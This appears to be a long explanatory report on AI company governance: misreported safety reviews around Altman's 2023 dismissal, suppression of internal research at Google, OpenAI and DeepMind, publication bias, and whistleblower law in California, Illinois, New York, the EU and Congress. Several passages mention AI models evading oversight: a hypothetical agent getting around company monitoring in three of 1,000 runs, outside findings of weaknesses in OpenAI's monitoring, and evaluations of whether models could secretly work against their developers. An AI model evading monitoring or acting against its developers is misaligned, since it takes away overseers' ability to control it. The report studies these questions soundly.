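The outside directors already had reason to doubt what Altman told them about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, meant to review new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

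Altman had also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it and the press took an interest.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had a similar complaint. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that she repeated this under oath in testimony for the Musk trial. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She accused Altman of misleading her about whether the model needed the board's review, but did not claim that the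 model was dangerous.

Sutskever used this episode in a 52-page memo about Altman. He testified in October 2025 that the outside directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, using a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He also sent them a critical memo about Brockman.

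Much of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, what Kwon had told Altman. At his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model, identified in the questions as GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had thought he knew. He now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". On this point his memo adds nothing to Murati's word, and the directors might have got much better evidence from a few phone calls.

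OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati became interim chief executive. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that this would defeat its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, testified that she answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission.

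More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever and Murati also signed. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept his seat (Fortune, 2024).

The letter shows how little the directors could do with their formal power once most of the staff opposed them. It is poor evidence of what employees thought about safety, because the directors had told them almost nothing, many were loyal to Altman, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares. Employees might have judged differently if they had seen Murati's screenshots, but Sutskever had sent the memo containing them only to the outside directors.

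Accounts also differ on whether the dismissal was about safety at all. That December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that it was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). But Warren and Trahan wrote that the vote rested partly on worries about "commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". Toner took part in the decision, so her account is the better evidence of the directors' reasons. Trust and safety overlap, though. Directors who don't attend safety reviews depend on the chief executive to tell them what happened there, so a false report might make them stop trusting him even if they didn't believe any particular model was dangerous.

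A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

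Those findings support neither side completely. The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, but they prepared badly, and Sutskever has since called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, issued by a committee of the new board, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers assessed Murati's claim about the safety review. The 2026 trial did not settle that claim either, because Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making business. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk announced that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

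The anonymous hotline was one of the reforms OpenAI announced with the summary. It would have suited Murati's complaint, since an investigator could have asked the legal department whether it had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review. Under the 2026 policy, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of a serious allegation, but the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI does not specify who that manager is when the complaint is about the chief executive.

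## Can staff publish findings the company would rather withhold?

A researcher who gets no answer from her managers or a hotline could try to publish her evidence so that other scientists can check it, but she would normally need the company's permission. AI companies publish some findings that embarrass them, but company reviewers can first change, delay or stop a paper. Internal messages from Google show reviewers using that power to protect the company's image as well as its secrets. Staff have since made similar accusations, mostly anonymously, against Google DeepMind and against OpenAI, which denies them.

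### From draft to publication

A paper usually has to pass technical, legal and security, and communications reviews before an executive approves it, though the order varies between companies. Technical reviewers, often colleagues, check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This review is the easiest to defend because it protects readers from mistakes. It becomes unfair if reviewers hold a paper that criticises the company's products to a higher standard than one that praises them.

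Legal and security reviewers have good reasons to cut trade secrets, personal data and details that an attacker could use. But lawyers also worry about how a court might use the company's own research. In 2020 Google researchers found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft described how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). After more than 100 email exchanges with reviewers, the researchers removed the discussion of legal risks but kept the main finding. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, later described in an internal email how the legal department had changed the paper, as BusinessLIVE's *Google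 to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reported. The cut spared Google from publishing an argument that someone could use against it in court, but it seems to have protected no secret and prevented no misuse.

Communications reviewers consider how a paper will sound to customers, journalists and legislators, and their review can easily turn a finding into a public-relations message. A senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on services such as YouTube. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the researchers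 had removed every reference to Google's products. These changes are hard to explain except as an effort to protect the company's reputation.

Executives decide whether and when a paper appears. They may withhold or delay it to stop competitors from copying a method, or because they dislike the result. Unless they have to give a reason, the author may not know why.

A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, is a company document from the start, so the staff who ran the tests have even less control over it. OpenAI has "the final say" on what goes into its system cards, according to answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Outside testers may publish what they find in a released model, but they need permission to publish results from before the release. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications teams both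 had to approve the report. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts, which included long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none affected the conclusions. Lawyers may well need to check such a report for secrets, but a communications team has no obvious expertise in that, so its right of approval is harder to justify.

Companies can also publish late. At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report its models' abilities and risks publicly. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called a preview, without the usual document on testing. It published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025).

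### The language-model paper at Google

Google began a "sensitive topics" review in June 2020, according to three employees. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis, race, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles or bias in Google's own services. On an internal page, Google warned staff that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

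In autumn 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google with Margaret Mitchell, submitted a paper to an academic conference with several colleagues. The paper highlighted racial bias in large language models, one of which Google used in its search engine, according to Fortune (2020). Vice reported that Google approved the paper on 8 October, a day after receiving it for internal review. The company later asked Gebru to withdraw it.

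Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff in an email that the paper was not good enough to publish, mainly because it overlooked relevant studies, including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced the email. Dean also wrote that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met several conditions, including telling her who had taken part in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate and that Dean had fired her.

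Missing citations are a normal scientific complaint, and Dean may have been right about them. But a reviewer who finds a gap usually asks the authors to fill it, and Google had already approved this paper. Dean also said that research teams must allow two weeks for review. Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff protest group, responded with internal data in which 41% of reviews took place after the deadline. If the data are right, Google held Gebru to a rule that it often ignored. But the data come from her supporters and don't show that the paper was good.

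Google refused to name the reviewers. Academic journals usually keep reviewers anonymous too, but their reviewers seldom work for the company whose technology the paper criticises. Reuters could not establish whether this paper went through the sensitive topics review. The conference published it in March 2021 despite Google's request.

Dean had pointed out that Google published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, so its reviewers did not block the whole subject, but we can't tell from that total how many papers they softened. Mitchell, who also objected to the reviews, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked work on grounds unrelated to good peer review. Google dismissed her in February 2021 (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). At a staff meeting that month, Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and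 was confusing". Google promised to change its procedures before July, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021).

### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a summary of a WIRED report. At least one other team member had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on harms such as job losses.

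Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that because OpenAI itself puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that he wanted OpenAI to build solutions as well. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said the team's scope had grown since OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

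That reply doesn't contradict Cunningham, because a growing team can publish more and still hold back bad news. Kwon's argument is a good reason for OpenAI to work on solutions but a weak reason to delay a finding, because governments and other researchers can't work on a problem they haven't heard about. Chatterji's reporting line supports Cunningham's worry. He answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane's job includes winning over governments, and an unwelcome study of unemployment could make that harder.

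Cunningham's reported message did not identify a suppressed study. More detail came in April 2026, when Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that, according to anonymous sources, Lehane had stopped or sidelined five projects. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, lists their subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
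- long-run economic forecasts

Sun's sources also described a rule against publishing anything about a problem until OpenAI had a solution. Lehane told her on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That is a reasonable objection to long-run forecasts about such a new technology. It applies poorly to the other four projects, because OpenAI could have carried them out largely with its own records of how people use ChatGPT and how much power and water its systems consume.

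In September 2025, OpenAI published estimates that as many as 80% of ChatGPT's earliest users were male but that by June slightly more users had typically female names, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). So the company did not treat gender as a forbidden subject, but it presented the unflattering figure together with the news that the gap had closed, roughly as one would expect if the alleged rule existed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the sidelined study would have found.

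OpenAI has also published bad news about its safety work, including that it had accidentally graded models on their written reasoning during training, a mistake like the one Anthropic admitted. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In October 2026 METR reported that two outside researchers had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, although OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI may therefore be more willing to admit technical faults, which it can fix, than effects on society that might invite regulation.

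Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which published an experiment where junior engineers using its coding tool worked little faster and understood their work less well. He adds that Anthropic's reputation rests partly on publishing such results. The company may have withheld other results that would harm it more.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 transformer paper, which described the design behind today's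 language models.

A valuable method kept from competitors is an ordinary trade secret, even if keeping it secret slows science. Withholding other findings is more questionable. According to Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, DeepMind stopped a paper that found its Gemini model less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. A comparison of finished products need not reveal how either works, so if the account is right, the most likely motive was to protect the company's reputation.

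The other paper exposed security flaws in ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly feared that the paper would look like an attack on OpenAI. A source close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block such research but follows responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker about a flaw and allow time to fix it before publishing. That would be a sound reason to delay publication, but it would not explain a refusal to publish after the flaw was fixed.

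The disputes reported at DeepMind in 2026 have been more about who controls its research than about publication. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Google appears not to have announced that it is relaxing the 2025 publication rules.

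### Ten studies, five papers

Suppose a company tests how its AI assistant changes the number of tasks that staff complete correctly. It runs ten equally sound studies, each in a different workplace. Five find gains of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the other five find losses of the same sizes, so the average effect is zero. If the company publishes only the gains, readers see an average improvement of 6%, even though every published paper is accurate and could pass strict peer review.

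Statistical analysis of only the published studies can make the error worse. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the assistant helps in nine workplaces out of ten or in only half of them. All five published studies found gains. That would happen 59% of the time if the assistant helped in nine workplaces out of ten and 3% of the time if it helped in half, so the published results favour "nine out of ten" by about 19 to 1. Adding the five unpublished studies, which found no gain, makes the results favour "half" by about 165 to 1.

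Readers who suspect that the company hides bad results can't correct for it, because they don't know whether five published gains came from five studies or from fifty. The reviewers may not notice the pattern either, because each refusal may look sensible alone. One reviewer can hold back a study because its sample was small, and another can hold back a different study because a product has since changed. Delay has the same effect while it lasts. If the company held only the five losses for six months, a legislature could vote in the meantime on the evidence of the five gains.

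### Possible remedies

Registration would let readers compare the number of studies a company starts with the number it publishes. The company would record each study's question and method with an outside body before the study began, so readers could later see if it had registered ten studies and published only five. Drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades until reforms required disclosure, and Saunders notes that compliance is still partial. An AI company could fairly object that a public register would reveal its plans to competitors. To address this, the outside body could keep the entries sealed for a year and publish only how many there were.

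A register can't include a study that nobody was allowed to start. Google's sensitive topics review applied before research began, and some of OpenAI's five projects may have ended at that stage too. Registration also suits planned tests better than exploratory work, because exploratory researchers often don't know their question until they have seen the data.

OpenAI says it will report how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. This promise works a little like registration, because a poor score would be hard to leave out without breaking it. But the promise lasts only while such monitoring remains "an important layer" of OpenAI's safety strategy, and OpenAI decides whether it does.

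METR faced the selection problem when it studied several companies at once in early 2026. The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any of them could leave silently before agreeing to the use of its private information. A company with worrying results had the most reason to leave. Naming the participants at the start would have prevented silent exits, but it might also have discouraged some companies from joining.

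A time limit on review would help only if staff could publish when the company missed the deadline. Otherwise the company could withhold a paper by not responding. Approval would also have to be final unless someone found a serious error or a security problem, because Google approved Gebru's paper within a day and then reversed the decision. Two weeks might be enough for a literature review but far too short for a paper that describes an unfixed security flaw.

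Written reasons for refusal would have made the Google dispute easier to judge. If Dean objected only that the paper left out relevant research, Gebru could have added it and asked for a new decision. A company could still disguise a worry about reputation as one about confidentiality, so someone outside the communications team would need to check the reasons. In November 2026, OpenAI accepted part of this idea for Apollo Research, an outside group that is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI could easily give its own researchers the same terms.

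A right to publish after leaving is the weakest of these remedies for research that depends on company data. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 partly to publish more freely, and Cunningham now works at METR. Both can write what they think, but former employees can't normally take the usage records they would need to prove claims about ChatGPT. Researchers also have to give up their jobs to use this right, and some contracts restrict what they can say afterwards. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a clause barring them from criticising Google for life. Google told them it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and removed the lifetime restriction for new hires but not from existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

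Companies might more easily accept a narrower right, under which former staff could say that a study exists, what question it was meant to answer and that the company did not publish it, but could not release any data. In the invented example, five such statements would be enough to warn readers not to trust the 6% figure.

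## What does the law protect?

An AI company can fire a researcher for speaking out, and a contract can keep her quiet after she leaves. Since January 2026, California law has protected some safety staff who report evidence of a catastrophic danger, or of a breach of the state's AI safety law, to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect them if they give the same evidence to an outside evaluator or publish it. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. A federal bill that would cover more people and more kinds of danger was still pending in November 2026.

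### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. They may not cover an employee who warns that a model is more dangerous than her managers believe, because underestimating a model is not in itself a crime.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how this gap affects AI staff in the United States. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. No single federal law covers whistleblowers at private companies, who rely instead on separate protections that are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. According to the article, nobody can be sure the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body.

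### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise OpenAI. He refused to sign, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so outsiders were likely to learn of it only from someone who hadn't signed.

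After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. But a threat to take back equity can silence people even if nobody carries it out.

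In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such reports, and it published the policy three months later.

Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

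- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff voice concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

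American legislators have since turned parts of the first two requests into law. The last request is the most contentious because it would let an employee decide for herself that the company's process had failed.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first of the new state laws. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

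The law protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition includes most safety testers. It may not include a capability researcher who happens to find a dangerous result, and it appears to leave out contractors.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a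 company's share price does not count as property damage.

An employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which is often more useful for scientific dissent. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A dispute about evidence can therefore become a report of lawbreaking if the company has published the disputed claim. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so she can be protected even if the company made an honest mistake.

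Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but the law also protects reports of violations. Their doubt that it would have protected an employee in the Hugging Face case is still mostly justified. An employee who foresaw the break-in would have needed either grounds to expect a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties, or a violation to report. She might not have found a violation, because OpenAI's legally binding framework covers internal use only in some cases.

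Her report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, outside researchers, the public, and California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives companies' own incident reports.

Under SB 53, companies may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully stop such an employee from going to the attorney general today. But the law would not have given Kokotajlo the right to warn the public, as he wanted to do.

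Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This goes further than OpenAI's policy, under which the compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's committee. The law allows a company to withhold a report from an officer accused in it but doesn't require this, so a researcher who accuses the chief executive of misstating a test can't be certain he won't see her complaint.

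California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees who fall outside SB 53's definition. As quoted in Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*, it protects reports of a suspected violation of state or federal law even if reporting is part of the employee's job. Without that provision, a company might argue that a safety tester who reported a bad result was only doing her job. SB 53 confirms that any employee can report a breach of it under the general law. Neither law protects a capability researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law.

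### New York and Illinois

New York removed protection for staff from its AI law before the law came into force. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The amended version, signed in March 2026, removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has ten sections, and none of them protects staff. The bill does forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

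New York's general whistleblower law is fairly strong. It protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A safety researcher in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California when reporting a danger that breaks no law, despite the cut to the RAISE Act. Few frontier researchers benefit, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco.

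Illinois's *Public Act 0538*, also known as SB 315, copies most of California's rules and defines a covered employee in almost the same words. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of those who can receive a report. Both SB 315 and California's SB 53 require an anonymous channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these duties as going beyond California's approach.

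Illinois's general Whistleblower Act differs more, because it already protects any employee who, in good faith, tells a government agency, supervisor, senior officer or board member about a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues name just New York as an exception to the rule that states protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is another.

SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The Act's general protections specify who must receive a report, but this sentence does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator or even a newspaper. A court might instead decide that legislators meant only the usual recipients. No court has ruled on this because the law is not yet in force.

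### The European Union

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Member states put the directive into effect through their own laws, so the details vary by country.

Protection under the EU whistleblower directive, too, depends on a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, so a badly misreported test could well be a breach. The directive also covers conduct that technically complies with the rules but defeats their purpose.

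Unlike California's law, the directive can also protect someone who publishes. She qualifies if she has already reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. She can also publish straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would probably not deal with it properly. This is close to the last request in the Right to Warn letter. These rules could protect a researcher in Dublin, but probably not one in San Francisco or at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

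### Claims made to investors

A prospectus, such as the one Anthropic published before its share sale, must not mislead investors about anything important to their decision, and that includes technical claims. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic's statement about its training delay was untrue. But if an employee knew that training had never been scheduled for the earlier date, she could report suspected fraud on investors without having to show that the model was dangerous.

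The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of publicly listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. None of the AI laws offers such a reward.

The SEC has already acted against exaggerated claims about AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites settled charges against two investment advisers over claims about their use of AI. A disputed safety test would be a harder case, because each side's figure might have some support and the difference might not matter to investors. Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. A company that frankly warns shareholders that its models could cause a disaster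 has met much of its duty to them without making the models any safer.

### One misreported test

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer tests whether an AI agent can get around the company's monitoring. The agent succeeds in three of 1,000 runs, but the published system card gives the figure as one in 1,000. She believes the company has misreported her test.

Before she decides where to report this, she needs to know how the company got its figure. If another team ran its own test and counted one evasion, the results are compatible and the card may be an honest summary of that test. If the card cites her test and someone dropped two of the evasions without a good reason, she has much better grounds to call it misleading. She should also be able to explain how evading the monitoring could lead to catastrophic harm, since SB 53 does not forbid misleading statements about minor faults.

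Each column of the table applies if she has these grounds, her job makes her a covered employee, and she works in the place named at the top.

| What she does | California | Illinois, from January 2027 | New York, general law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a meeting | Protected if someone with authority over her, or able to correct the problem, is there | Protected if she tells a supervisor, senior officer or director | Protected if she tells a supervisor | Probably protected, more safely through the formal channel |
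| Tells a regulator | Protected: attorney general or federal authority | Protected: any government agency | Protected, usually after she has tried to tell a supervisor | Protected, even if she has not told the company |
| Tells an outside evaluator | Not protected, unless it is a federal body | Unclear | Not protected | Not protected, unless it is an official reporting body |
| Publishes | Not protected | Unclear | Not protected | Protected under strict conditions |

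Her wording in the meeting could matter later. If she says only "I get a higher number", the company can argue that everyone understood this as routine disagreement, which is part of a safety researcher's job. If she says that the card misstates her result and may break state law, and repeats this in an email to her manager, she has a record of a protected report. Mentioning the law to colleagues may seem hostile when the figure could be a typo. A cautious researcher might ask for a correction first and raise the legal point only if colleagues refuse.

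California's attorney general can treat the discrepancy as a possible offence, which the employee's manager may be unwilling to do, and can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 protects the employee for making the report, but it leaves the scientific question open because it does not require the attorney general to rerun the test or tell her what he concluded.

An outside evaluator such as METR might be the best judge of her evidence. If the company's agreement with the evaluator allows staff to share such results, she needs no special protection. Without that permission, the company could treat the conversation as a leak. Illinois's Whistleblower Act may help here, because it also covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, provided the supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. Legislators probably had suppliers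 and contractors in mind, but an evaluator under contract seems to fit the wording.

If an employee in California publishes her concerns, SB 53 doesn't protect her for doing so, although the company still can't punish her for having told the attorney general the same thing. She would then have to rely on public opinion and the company's reluctance to look vindictive.

### Proving retaliation

American employers can usually dismiss staff for a bad reason or no reason, but not for a reason that a statute forbids. Under SB 53, an employee must first show that she made a protected report and that the company then dismissed or otherwise harmed her. She must also show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor", though it need not have been the main reason.

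If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than the one she had to meet, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never made the report. Suppose the company says it dismissed her for copying test logs to her own laptop. The court thinks there is a 60% chance that her report contributed to the decision, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the logs anyway. She wins, because 60% meets her standard of proof but not the company's.

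California's general law works the same way. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the state's supreme court settled this in January 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. The court rejected a framework from a 1973 federal case that requires the employee to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The European directive favours employees even more. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes a link between the two, and the employer has to justify what it did.

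These rules make retaliation easier to prove, but the employee still needs evidence. This might include a manager's angry message about the report, a dismissal soon afterwards, or a colleague who copied the same logs and kept his job. Most of it is in the company's files. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation harder to prove, since a company that didn't know who made the report can hardly have punished her for it. The general law partly deals with this by also forbidding a company to retaliate because it suspects an employee has made a report or might make one.

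Unlike most whistleblowers, a safety tester may dispute a dozen figures in a year, which lets the company say that it dismissed her for being difficult to work with. She then has to show which disputes were protected reports and which were ordinary arguments. Sayidali and colleagues, citing a disputed dismissal at OpenAI, argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company.

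An employee who wins a case under the general law can recover damages, legal costs and a civil penalty, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 for each violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. The employee's lost pay and equity could come to far more.

SB 53 also lets her ask for a temporary order before trial. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the company's action would scare other staff into silence. It can keep the order in force during an appeal. If an order restored her to her job within weeks, she might be back before the company decided whether to release the model, while damages awarded two years later would come too late to affect that decision.

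Illinois's new AI law contains none of these provisions on proof, costs or temporary orders, and it gives individuals no right to sue over violations. A researcher there would probably bring her case under the general Whistleblower Act.

### The bill in Congress

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

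Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. An employee who reasonably believed a model posed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security would not have to name a law it broke. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would also bar contracts that force staff in advance to take disputes to private arbitration, where the public can't see them. They call it the strongest of the federal proposals but find three gaps in those proposals.

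In the case of the misreported test, the federal bill would help the researcher most if the company had published nothing. She could not then rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and she might not be able to show a risk of 50 casualties. Under the bill, she could still argue that the company was ignoring a specific danger.

Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Grassley will lose his committee chair, but the proposal could still pass because it has supporters in both parties.

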